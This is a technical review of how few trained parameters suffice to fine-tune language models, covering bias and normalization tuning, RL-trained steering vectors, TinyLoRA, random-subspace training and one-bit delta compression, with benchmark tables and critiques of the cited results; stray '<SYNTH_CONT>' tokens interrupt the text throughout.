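On eight language-understanding datasets, the larger BERT averaged 79.9 with full fine-tuning, 76.1 with LN-tuning and 74.8 with BitFit. LN-tuning trained 0.03% of the parameters and BitFit 0.07%. Most of LN-tuning's lead over BitFit came from one dataset, though it also led on the smaller BERT. Training both sets of parameters raised the average to 76.8. BitFit already includes the normalization layers' biases, so the improvement over BitFit presumably came from the gains.

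The difference was larger when GPT-2 Medium, a model that continues text, had to summarize conversations. Full fine-tuning scored 41.6 on ROUGE-L, LN-tuning 39.5 and BitFit 36.2. Both small methods achieved most of full fine-tuning's performance on one task at a time, which is much easier than learning to handle any request.

### Adding biases to models that have none

Many later models, like Llama-3.1-8B, have few or no biases, and their root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm) has only a gain. In such a model, BitFit would have little or nothing to train and LN-tuning would train only gains, so "bias tuning" a current model often means adding new vectors. Unlike a LoRA update, these vectors can't be merged into the existing weights after training, but adding them takes almost no compute when the model runs.

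The choice of where to add them matters. Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*, compared biases on the queries, keys and values of attention. For the current token, attention computes a query q, and for each token i that it can draw on, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight on token i is

a_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

where d is the length of a key. The output is the weighted sum Σ a_i v_i.

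A bias b on the keys adds the same amount, q·b/√d, to the score of every token. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights don't change and the bias has no effect. A bias on the queries adds b·k_i/√d, which differs between tokens, so it can redirect attention. Huang and colleagues argue that its effect is limited because attention usually puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, and small changes in the scores then hardly alter the weights. (A large enough bias still could.)

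A bias on the values passes straight through. Because the weights sum to one,

Σ a_i (v_i + b) = Σ a_i v_i + b

A value bias shifts the attention layer's output by the same vector whatever the input, and that shift can change what later layers compute. In models whose value vectors are as wide as the hidden state, a value bias is as flexible as a bias added after the whole attention block. Llama-3.1-8B's value matrix has only 1,024 outputs, so a value bias there can produce a narrower range of shifts.

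Experiments bore out this ranking. In OPT-6.7B, a model that has biases of its own, training the key biases left accuracy on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, at exactly the untuned 61.2%. Query biases raised it to 80.3% and value biases to 95.2%. Huang and colleagues also added biases to Llama-2-7B, and compared them with LoRA on SST-2, on COPA (choosing a cause or effect) and on SQuAD (answering questions about a passage):

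| Trained in Llama-2-7B | Share of parameters | SST-2 | COPA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added value biases | 0.002% | 94.9 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| Added query biases | 0.002% | 90.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 |
| Added key biases | 0.002% | 68.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| LoRA | 0.06% | 95.6 | 83.3 | 90.4 |

The value biases scored at most about a point below LoRA, and sometimes above it, with a thirtieth of its parameters. Key biases may have some effect in this model because Llama rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A bias added before the rotation therefore contributes a different amount at each position and no longer cancels.

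Huang and colleagues make their main claim for low-data regimes, such as 1,000 training examples for SST-2. With more data, value biases still led on BERT, but their lead over query biases on SST-2 shrank from 5.8 points to 2.3. *Look Within or Look Beyond* (2025) similarly describes BitFit as particularly useful for tuning large models on smaller datasets. Instruction tuning usually uses tens of thousands of examples or more, and the tests in *BEFT* again covered one task at a time.

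### Bias tuning on instruction data

Pengfei He (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning*, tested several methods that train few parameters, all on the same instruction data. The model was a 3-billion-parameter T5, an older design, further trained to continue text. It trained on 707 tasks from SuperNI, a collection of tasks with expert-written instructions, using 100 examples per task, and was then tested on 119 tasks it had never seen. This test is close to instruction following, since the model has to work out each new task from its description.

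He tried five learning rates for every method, along with several sizes for the methods that have one. These were the best ROUGE-L scores:

| Method | Trainable share | ROUGE-L on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 47.8 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 9.6% | 47.1 |
| Adapter (small added networks) | 6.6% | 46.7 |
| Prefix tuning (trained vectors inside attention) | 0.9% | 41.6 |
| BitFit | 0.04% | 41.5 |
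| Prompt tuning (trained vectors before the input) | 0.001% | 16.3 |

BitFit scored 6.3 points below full fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include the untuned model's score, which is needed to calculate how much of full fine-tuning's gain BitFit achieved. Prompt tuning showed no effective learning, so its score of 16.3 can serve as a rough substitute. On that assumption, BitFit achieved about 80% of the gain and LoRA about 98%.

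A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because BitFit did best at a rate inside the range that Pengfei He searched and worse at higher and lower rates. He attributes the shortfall to the limited expressivity of biases alone. Parameter count can't fully explain it, since prefix tuning had more than 20 times as many trainable parameters and scored the same.

However, the comparison with LoRA varies both the kind of update and the number of trained parameters. The winning LoRA trained 240 times as many parameters as BitFit, and even rank 8, the lowest in the search, would have trained about four times as many. The LoRA updates also covered only the query and key matrices, a placement to avoid, judging by the work of Dettmers and colleagues and Thinking Machines. ROUGE-L is as crude a test here as it was for Dettmers and colleagues.

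He left BitFit out of his later runs, which trained Llama-2-7B on a broader mixture of instructions. In those runs, even rank-512 LoRA averaged 38.8 over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding, compared with 43.4 for full fine-tuning. On coding, LoRA scored 19.7, compared with 33.9 for full fine-tuning.

No one seems to have run a test in 2025 or 2026 that trained only the biases or only the gains of a current text model on general instructions and scored the result on IFEval or a chat benchmark, so the evidence for current models is indirect.

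### Gains alone in models that read images

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) came closest to a gain-only test in *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, where they turned text models into models that answer questions about images. Their systems have a vision encoder, which converts an image into vectors, and a connector, which translates those vectors into a form the language model can process. They first trained the connector on captioned images, then tuned the system on 80,000 image-and-text examples, including conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning problems.

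Their best-known result is that tuning normalization beat LoRA by over 20% on average in 13B models, with 41.9% fewer trainable parameters. But in this version they also trained the connector, the word embeddings and the output layer, which brought the total to 2.5% of the parameters in the 13B models and 3.78% in the 7B models. The normalization parameters were about a thousandth of that total.

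Zhao and colleagues also tested a stricter version that froze everything except normalization in the second stage, training 0.004% of a 7B model's parameters. This is the share one would expect from the gains of Llama-2-7B, which uses RMSNorm despite the "LayerNorm" in the paper's title. This version beat LoRA by an average of 4.3% over five benchmarks.

The Llama-2-7B results are the most relevant because it was a base model with no earlier instruction tuning. In the table below, perception is part of MME, a broad test of image understanding. The caption columns give CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human-written captions. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image.

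| Trained in the second stage | Share | Perception | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | POPE (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95.7% | 661 | 65.1 | 31.6 | 58.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32, with connector, embeddings and output layer | 5.92% | 395 | 62.0 | 26.2 | 52.6 |
| Gains, with connector, embeddings and output layer | 3.78% | 583 | 88.9 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
| Gains only | 0.004% | 543 | 65.1 | 46.9 | 51.7 |

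Tuning only the gains matched or beat full fine-tuning on captions but fell short on perception. It scored 51.7 on POPE, which is barely better than guessing because the benchmark has equal numbers of yes and no answers, and LoRA did little better. The results also varied a lot between models. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which already followed instructions, tuning only the gains scored 372 on perception, less than half of full fine-tuning's 805.

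It would be surprising if tuning 266,000 parameters taught a model more about images than tuning 7 billion, so the caption scores need another explanation. The reference captions are short, but much of the tuning data is conversation and detailed description, so full tuning may have lowered the model's score by making it wordier. Overfitting may also have contributed.

Zhao and colleagues interpret their results as domain adaptation, in which the language model already has the abilities it needs and normalization adjusts them to a new kind of input. This fits the re-expression reading, but the connector had already learned to translate images in the first stage of training. The benchmarks also test only captions and short answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a gain-tuned model would follow a more detailed instruction, such as to write three paragraphs without commas.

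### One vector per layer for mathematics

The strongest results for added biases come from reinforcement learning (RL). In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector to each layer's output and froze all the original weights. Researchers usually compute these vectors, often called steering vectors, by comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts, but here they were trained with RL. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and earned a reward for a correct final answer inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command.

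Early experiments covered four models, one of them already instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy when training and test problems came from the same collection:

| Model | Test | Untuned | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
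| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

For the Llama base model, the vectors recovered 92% of the performance gap on GSM8K and 80% on MATH. Rank-4 LoRA beat them in all six comparisons on base models, usually by 2 to 5 points, and did slightly worse on the instruction-tuned one. Sinii and colleagues think LoRA did better because what it adds can vary with the input, while a vector adds the same thing every time.

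On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored lower with full fine-tuning than with either small method, so the full fine-tuning scores are not a firm upper bound. Sinii and colleagues attribute this result to a regularizing effect of training so few parameters, but acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

The gap nearly closed in later experiments with a larger set of problems. In the published version, Sinii and colleagues report that training one vector per layer matches full RL training while adding only about 0.0016% more parameters to an 8B model. *Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for seven models. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.3 to 23.2 with the vectors and to 22.7 with full training. The two methods scored within a point of each other on all five Qwen models, but 2.4 points apart on the Llama-3.1-8B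 base model, where both scored below 12.

These vectors may have taught the base models more about how to answer than about mathematics. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B can probably solve more grade-school problems than its score of about 1% suggests, because a base model also earns nothing when it rambles or gives the right number without a box. Vectors trained only on GSM8K raised its MATH score to 22.8%, slightly more than vectors trained on MATH itself. If training had mainly supplied the skills for harder problems, training on easy problems should have worked less well.

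*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of how the vectors work, is consistent with this. It found that the last layer's vector acts mostly on the first word of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. This is close to a fixed bias on output tokens. Because the model continues from its own opening, this small change can affect the entire answer. The vector one layer earlier leaves attention patterns largely intact and works through the feed-forward block and the output matrix to make words that describe a process more likely. The vectors also transfer to other models of the same family, so what they encode isn't specific to one set of weights.

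Adding a fixed vector suits mathematics problems because nearly all of them call for the same kind of response, in which the model works through the steps and then boxes the answer. General instructions call for more varied responses, from a poem to a single word. A fixed vector can make a model more likely to follow the prompt, but the frozen weights must determine what response the prompt calls for.

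Very small updates also don't always suffice for mathematics. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compares more than 12 methods for RL with checkable answers and reports that VeRA and rank-1 updates severely limited reasoning. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already learned from a stronger model to write long chains of reasoning. They had little left to learn about how to answer, so further gains may have depended on changes that a few vectors can't make. This could explain why the result differs from the near-parity on base models, but so could differences in training settings.

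## Can a few hundred numbers, or fewer, do the work?

Adding one vector per layer still takes 131,072 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, researchers trained only 13 numbers, about ten thousand times fewer. Such extreme results come from mathematics problems, and mostly from models that were already instruction-tuned, so they don't show that a base model can learn to answer requests this way. The closest evidence for models straight from pretraining is that training 10 to 100 numbers can recover up to half of the performance gap on a task, while recovering 95% takes thousands or tens of thousands.

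### Training in a random subspace

The idea is older than LoRA. Let θ₀ be the list of a model's D weights before training. Instead of adjusting each weight, one draws a fixed random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trains only a short vector z of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Each column of P is a random direction in weight space, and the matching entry of z sets how far to move along it. Because z starts at zero, training begins at θ₀. The gradient for z is Pᵀ times the usual gradient for the weights, so ordinary training methods still work. The weights, however, can only move within a d-dimensional slice of the space.

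Li, Farkhoor and colleagues used this method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They found the intrinsic dimension by training the same network with larger and larger d until it reached the required share of normal performance. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the measurement to fine-tuning language models. Their work produced the RoBERTa result mentioned earlier, which used about 200 trainable numbers.

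Geometry suggests why a random slice can be enough. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost never hits a given point or another given line, but it nearly always crosses a given plane. More generally, a random d-dimensional slice can be expected to meet a set of solutions if d plus the dimension of that set is at least D. If 200 random directions are enough in a model with over a hundred million weights, the solutions must extend in all but about 200 of the dimensions. (This treats them as a flat, endless surface, which real solutions are not.)

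A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that solutions are plentiful. It also counts against the view that training has to find a few special directions among the weights, because a random d-dimensional slice of a model's D weights contains, on average, only d/D of the squared length of any direction picked in advance. With 200 dimensions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 40 million. But many different changes to the weights might still have the same effect on the activations, so the result doesn't settle whether the low-dimensional reading is right.

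The intrinsic dimension depends on the task as well as the model. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image classifier needed more random directions to learn 100 categories than to learn 10, although the two networks had almost the same number of parameters. It also describes fine-tuning bert-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, to recognize the sentiment of film reviews. Performance rose sharply between two of the tested values of d. The paper advises against applying these findings to large language models without more experiments, and following instructions is a much broader task than sorting reviews.

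### From LoRA to a single trainable number

LoRA can't get down to a few hundred numbers, because even at rank 1 each of its two matrices has as many entries as the model is wide. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) got around this limit with TinyLoRA, which builds on an earlier variant, LoRA-XS.

Both methods start by splitting a pretrained matrix W into a sum of simple terms, its singular value decomposition:

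W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the strength σᵢ and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping only the first r terms gives the approximation W ≈ UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions, and Σ has the strengths on its diagonal.

LoRA-XS freezes all of these and puts a small trainable matrix R, with r rows and r columns, in the middle:

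W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

It trains r² numbers per matrix, however wide the model is. At r = 1, R is a single number that strengthens or weakens the strongest term of W. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices in its layers, so it would have 224 trainable parameters.

LoRA-XS can only recombine the directions in which the pretrained matrix already acts most strongly. When Hu and colleagues examined an ordinary LoRA update in GPT-3, it mainly amplified directions in which the original matrix was weak. If any of those weak directions were necessary, LoRA-XS should fail. The two results come from different tasks and models, but they suggest that an update can work in more than one set of directions.

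TinyLoRA shrinks R further. It replaces the r² free numbers with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, each the same size as R:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Training adjusts only the u weights, v₁ to vᵤ. If u is 1, R is a fixed random pattern and training sets its strength and sign.

Suppose r is 2, the two strengths in Σ are 10 and 4, and the random matrix P₁ has the rows (0.3, −1.1) and (0.8, 0.2). An input of length 1 along v₁ originally produces an output of 10 along u₁. If training sets the one number to 0.1, the first column of R becomes (0.03, 0.08). Multiplying by the strengths gives 0.3 and 0.32, so the layer's output gains 0.3 along u₁ and 0.32 along u₂. A trained value of 0.2 would double both amounts, but no value can change their ratio.

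That still leaves at least one number per matrix. Sharing the same vector v among several matrices reduces the total further. If each of n layers has m matrices and each vector serves a group of n_tie matrices, the total is nmu/n_tie. With u = 1 and one group for the whole model, a single number controls the entire update. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one parameter per matrix makes 196. One parameter for every 16 matrices makes 13, if the last group is allowed to be smaller.

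TinyLoRA is a form of random-subspace training, since the change to the weights is a fixed linear function of the trained numbers, but it restricts that change to the strongest singular directions of each matrix. Thirteen trained numbers can still alter nearly every weight in those matrices. The singular directions can be computed from the pretrained weights and the random matrices from a seed, so the update itself takes up only 26 bytes at 16 bits per number.

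Morris and colleagues also looked for the best way to use so few parameters, testing 3B models from the Qwen and Llama families. Raising r from 1 to 2 helped a little, but higher values did worse, perhaps because a tiny vector is harder to optimize when it controls more frozen directions. Giving each matrix its own number worked better than giving groups of matrices a longer shared vector. When matrices had to share, grouping them by similar depth worked better than grouping them by type, such as query matrices. For the same total size in bytes, 32-bit numbers did better than 16-bit numbers.

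### Thirteen numbers on grade-school mathematics

The best-known TinyLoRA result comes from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on GSM8K word problems. Morris and colleagues compared SFT with RL that rewarded correct final answers. The RL runs made three passes through 7,500 training problems, with four solutions per problem on each pass. For each update size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, averaged the results for each over three random seeds, and kept the best.

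| Trained numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single number with RL raised accuracy by about 4 points. SFT worked best when it updated at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues also describe the RL result for 120 numbers as 95% of the improvement from full training. This isn't the same as 95% accuracy, so the exact score is a little uncertain.

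An update of 26 bytes is too small to store the answers to 7,500 problems. Its 208 bits allow at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, and a standard statistical bound limits how far any of them can overfit. With K candidate models fixed in advance and n independent training problems, there is a 95% chance that no candidate's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than

√((ln K + ln 20) / 2n)

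For K = 2²⁰⁸ and n = 7,500, this comes to about 10 percentage points. The formula gives no guarantee for an update with billions of free numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore uses TinyLoRA to obtain a more refined bound for models trained with RL.

The bound covers only memorization in the 13 numbers. It assumes that the frozen weights don't depend on the training problems, which is false if the model saw those problems in pretraining.

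### Why RL might need fewer numbers than SFT

Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs less capacity because its signal is sparse but clean. As in Thinking Machines' argument, all the useful information is in the rewards. A model's solutions vary in many ways, but only the features that affect correctness are consistently associated with reward. The model writes new solutions in every pass through the data, so the irrelevant variation tends to cancel out.

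In SFT, the model trains on one example solution per problem, and nothing marks which parts of it matter. The loss rewards the model for predicting the wording and layout as well as the reasoning. A model with only 13 trainable parameters may use much of its small capacity on details that don't improve its answers.

This is a hypothesis, and the experiment's results have another possible explanation. In SFT the model had to imitate solutions from another source, whereas in RL it learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently. Running SFT on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the two explanations. If SFT then matched RL with 13 numbers, the source of the solutions would be the more likely cause.

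SFT with 13 numbers still achieved 7 of RL's 15 points of improvement, so the difference is also one of degree. It still matters for instruction following, because instruction tuning commonly begins with SFT on responses written by people or other models, and the tiny updates did worse under those conditions.

### What the models could do before training

Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen models on 8,523 harder problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to the AIME competition. The table below gives the average scores and, in brackets, the performance gap recovered. The middle columns show results for roughly one trained number per 16 matrices, one per matrix and two per matrix.

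| Model, as labelled | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | 392 or 504 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (29%) | 45.0 (80%) | 46.1 (88%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (66%) | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | not tested | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 59.5 |

Training the same 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gap in the 7B instruction-tuned model but only 29% in the mathematics model. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the mathematics model scored slightly lower with 196 trained numbers (62.0) than with none (63.6).

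The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study that applied RL directly to base models. The six scores they list for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are the same ones *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists for the untrained base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Either the later paper mislabels the model, or the 87% calculation compares a tuned instruction model with an untrained base model.

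If Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version, its average before training may have been well above 40.3. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a score of 75.5 on MATH for that version, while the untrained score in the table's data is 64.6 on MATH500. After training 13 numbers, the model scored 74.6 on MATH500, so it may not have improved on those problems at all. The two tests don't use exactly the same problems or necessarily the same prompts, but the 11-point difference between 75.5 and 64.6 is large. If the label is wrong and the model was the base version, training 13 numbers raised a base model's average from 40 to 50, which makes the result much more relevant to base models.

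The starting score on GSM8K is also unclear. The model labelled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% in the GSM8K experiment and 88.2% in the comparison across six benchmarks, so an improvement to roughly 91% could be a gain of about 15 points or only about 3. The 3B model has a similar discrepancy, with a score before training of 76.0% in one experiment and apparently below 60% in another.

Differences in the prompt or in how a program extracts the answer could cause such discrepancies. These differences would also make small updates look more powerful, since training might mostly correct the form of the answers. The vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues seemed to do this in base models.

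The experiments don't test general instruction following, whichever model the 7B row describes. Morris and colleagues say they used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which could already answer questions before TinyLoRA training. They tested the models only on mathematics, and they caution that the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

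Morris and colleagues guess that the model may already have the knowledge needed to solve the problems, so that the 13 numbers only have to change the style of its answers, for instance by making solutions longer. In their runs on the harder problems, models with more trained parameters tended to write longer responses and earn higher rewards. This fits their guess, but longer responses could also be a by-product of some other change.

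### Possible exposure to the test problems

Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5 needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, the 3B Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, and the 3B Llama model averaged 60%. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, but it reached 85% with 500.

One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. Morris and colleagues raise this themselves, citing a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues on data contamination in RL. Thinking Machines had left Qwen out of its GSM8K and MATH experiments because of a related concern. If a model has practised on such problems or memorized some of them, training may only need to get it to use what it learned. A very small update could then raise the score a lot, but that would be weak evidence of how many numbers a new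 kind of problem would require.

The Weekly Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a newsletter article, asked whether the result was "just Qwen, again" and described the experiments as incomplete. Its author still thought the main point held for Llama 3, which also learned with only a few bytes of trained parameters. The Llama results suggest that pretraining exposure specific to Qwen can't explain everything. The number of parameters Llama needed is probably the safer guide, though its pretraining could also have included GSM8K, which has been public since 2021.

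### Choosing the parameters at random

In a random subspace, each trained number changes many weights at once. A more direct way to limit training is to train some randomly chosen parameters and freeze the rest. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how performance depends on how many parameters are trained.

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. This is closer to the base model case than most of the TinyLoRA experiments are, because the starting model has only had pretraining. But the result concerns performance on particular tasks, and a model can improve at a task without learning to handle requests in general.

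A logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S, fits the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained parameters grows. For example, a hypothetical curve that is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count, and passes through 50% at 50 parameters and 95% at 10,000, would reach 22% at 5 parameters and 78% at 500. Going from 50% to 95% would require 200 times as many parameters, and the model would improve gradually rather than suddenly succeed at some particular number.

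Whether a hundred parameters are enough therefore depends on how much of the gap one wants to recover. The paper reports that the curve holds across task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and that the pattern persists when the model uses more computation to answer.

The proposed explanation is that each trained parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. Similarly, a page number is far shorter than the page it refers to, but it is useful only if that page exists. The paper therefore suggests that the number of parameters needed could help distinguish elicitation from teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) develops a related measure based on bits.

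The success of random choices also implies that no particular set of parameters is essential. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) found the same at a larger scale. Running RL on a random 1% of a model's parameters matched or exceeded full RL training in three models and two kinds of task. Different random selections all worked, although two selections had less than 0.5% of their combined parameters in common, about what chance would produce.

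One percent of an 8-billion-parameter model is still 80 million numbers, so this result is not direct evidence about updates of a few hundred. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the result to RL limiting how much each step changes the model's outputs. They argue that this confines the updates to a low-dimensional subspace, for which many different selections of weights work equally well. If so, both readings would be partly right, because the necessary change would have few dimensions but could be made almost anywhere in the model.

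### Larger models need fewer numbers

In TinyLoRA's experiments with the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of full fine-tuning's performance. Because the absolute number fell, the share of the model's parameters fell even faster.

The scores on the six mathematics benchmarks show the same pattern, though the starting scores are a reason for caution. Sixteen numbers recovered 29% of the gap in the 3B model, while 13 recovered 66% in the 7B model. The gaps were almost equal, at 15.3 and 14.9 points, so the larger model didn't do better merely because it had less to gain. With about two numbers per matrix, the results were closer, at 88% for the 3B model and 95% for the 7B model.

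Morris and colleagues infer that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks by changing a handful of numbers. They are extrapolating well beyond the model sizes they tested, and their evidence comes from instruction-tuned models solving mathematics problems. Larger models also tend to be better at mathematics before any further training, so they could need fewer trained numbers because of how much they already know rather than because of their size.

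*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* supports the link with existing ability. SFT on only 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, substantially improved reasoning in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 1.5B and 7B versions improved little or got worse. The smaller models did get better at predicting the text of held-out solutions, so they had learned what such reasoning looks like.

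Having more weights to train doesn't explain the 32B model's advantage. It still improved substantially when the researchers trained only a rank-1 LoRA with about 10 million parameters, 0.03% as many as in the full model. They suggest that the larger model already had part of the reasoning ability. Their 7B result looks worse than that of Morris and colleagues, but their 7B model had to learn from another model's long solutions, whereas the model in TinyLoRA's RL runs learned from its own.

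Gan and Isola offer a geometric explanation in *Neural Thickets*. They report that the region around a model's pretrained weights already contains versions of the model that are good at particular tasks. These versions are sparse in small models and dense in large ones, so a search should need to try fewer random directions to find one in a larger model.

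## How far can the weight difference of a finished chat model be compressed?

Another way to get a small change is to train every weight, subtract the base model's weights, and store an approximation of the difference. For chat models released in 2023, storing only the sign of each weight's change and a few scale factors keeps most of what tuning added. Models tuned on far more data lose much more under the same compression, although instruction following declines less than coding or mathematics.

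As with VeRA, people usually compress the difference to store many tuned versions of one model in less space, keeping one full copy of the base and a small file for each version.

### One sign for every weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, replace the delta Δ of each weight matrix with

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ)

Here sign(Δ) contains +1 wherever tuning increased a weight and −1 everywhere else, and α is one number for the whole matrix. The squared error is smallest when α is the average absolute value of the entries of Δ.

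Suppose tuning changed a small matrix by adding one with rows (0.02, −0.01) and (−0.03, 0.04). The stored version keeps each entry's sign but replaces its size with the average absolute value, 0.025, which gives rows (0.025, −0.025) and (−0.025, 0.025). The squares of the original entries add up to 0.0030 and the squared errors to 0.0005, so the approximation keeps five sixths of the sum of squares.

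The share it keeps is the square of the entries' average absolute value divided by the average of their squares. If the entries follow a normal distribution, this is 2/π, or about 64%. The share is lower if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

A small error in the weights can still cause a large error in the model's output, so Liu and colleagues then adjust the scales. They freeze the signs and train each α so that the compressed model's logits (the scores it gives to every possible next token) match those of the original tuned model. This takes 200 training steps on 800 short passages of ordinary web text. Llama 2-7B has 224 matrices in its layers, so only 224 numbers change. Some TinyLoRA runs train about as few, but here the signs already hold the result of full training.

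### What survives in Llama 2 Chat

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 tuned models. The table shows the results for Llama 2-7B Chat and for low-rank versions of the same delta. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Llama 2-7B | 38.96 | 13.57 | not tested |
| Llama 2-7B Chat, uncompressed | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
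| One-bit delta, before tuning the scales | 41.10 | 18.27 | 6.31 |
| One-bit delta, after tuning the scales | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |
| Rank-16 delta, before tuning | 42.57 | 7.13 | 4.73 |
| Rank-16 delta, after tuning | 42.42 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Rank-128 delta, before tuning | 43.90 | 17.82 | 5.68 |
| Rank-128 delta, after tuning | 43.32 | 11.83 | 5.85 |

Tuning the scales raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 34% to 94% on TruthfulQA and from 51% to 73% on GSM8K. The MT-Bench score for chat quality ended only 0.09 points below the original.

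Liu and colleagues also report an average over four tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they warn against relying much on it. Base models already do well on those tests, so a compressed model could score well even if it had lost everything tuning added. The base model's average (60.53) was slightly higher than the chat model's (59.81).

A judge's grade can also fail to reflect a loss of precision in following instructions. Liu and colleagues show two slogans that compressed versions of another chat model, Zephyr-7B-β, wrote for a prompt asking for fewer than ten words. Before scale tuning, the slogan had 17 words and GPT-4 gave it 4 out of 10. After tuning, it had ten words and got 8. Neither slogan had fewer than ten words, so a program like those IFEval uses would have failed both.

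OpenChat 3.5, a chat model tuned from Mistral-7B, lost the most on mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 68.84 to 57.70, while its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.74 to 7.38. Liu and colleagues caution that compression may remove part of a model's alignment training, and they call for better tests to detect this.

### A separate scale for each row or column

With a single scale per matrix, every weight appears to have changed by the same amount. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) keeps the signs but uses one scale for each row or each column.

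In the example above, the two rows have average absolute values of 0.015 and 0.035. With these as scales, every entry is off by 0.005, and the approximation keeps 97% of the squared size instead of 83%. Column scales wouldn't help here, because both columns average 0.025. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov therefore fit both row scales and column scales to each matrix and keep whichever better reproduces the layer's output. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the extra scales add about 6 MB to a file of roughly 3 GB.

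They tested three pairs of base and tuned models on five multiple-choice tests of science and common sense:

| Tuned model | Uncompressed | One scale per matrix | One scale per row or column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.26 | 69.95 | 70.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.34 | 71.05 | 71.71 |
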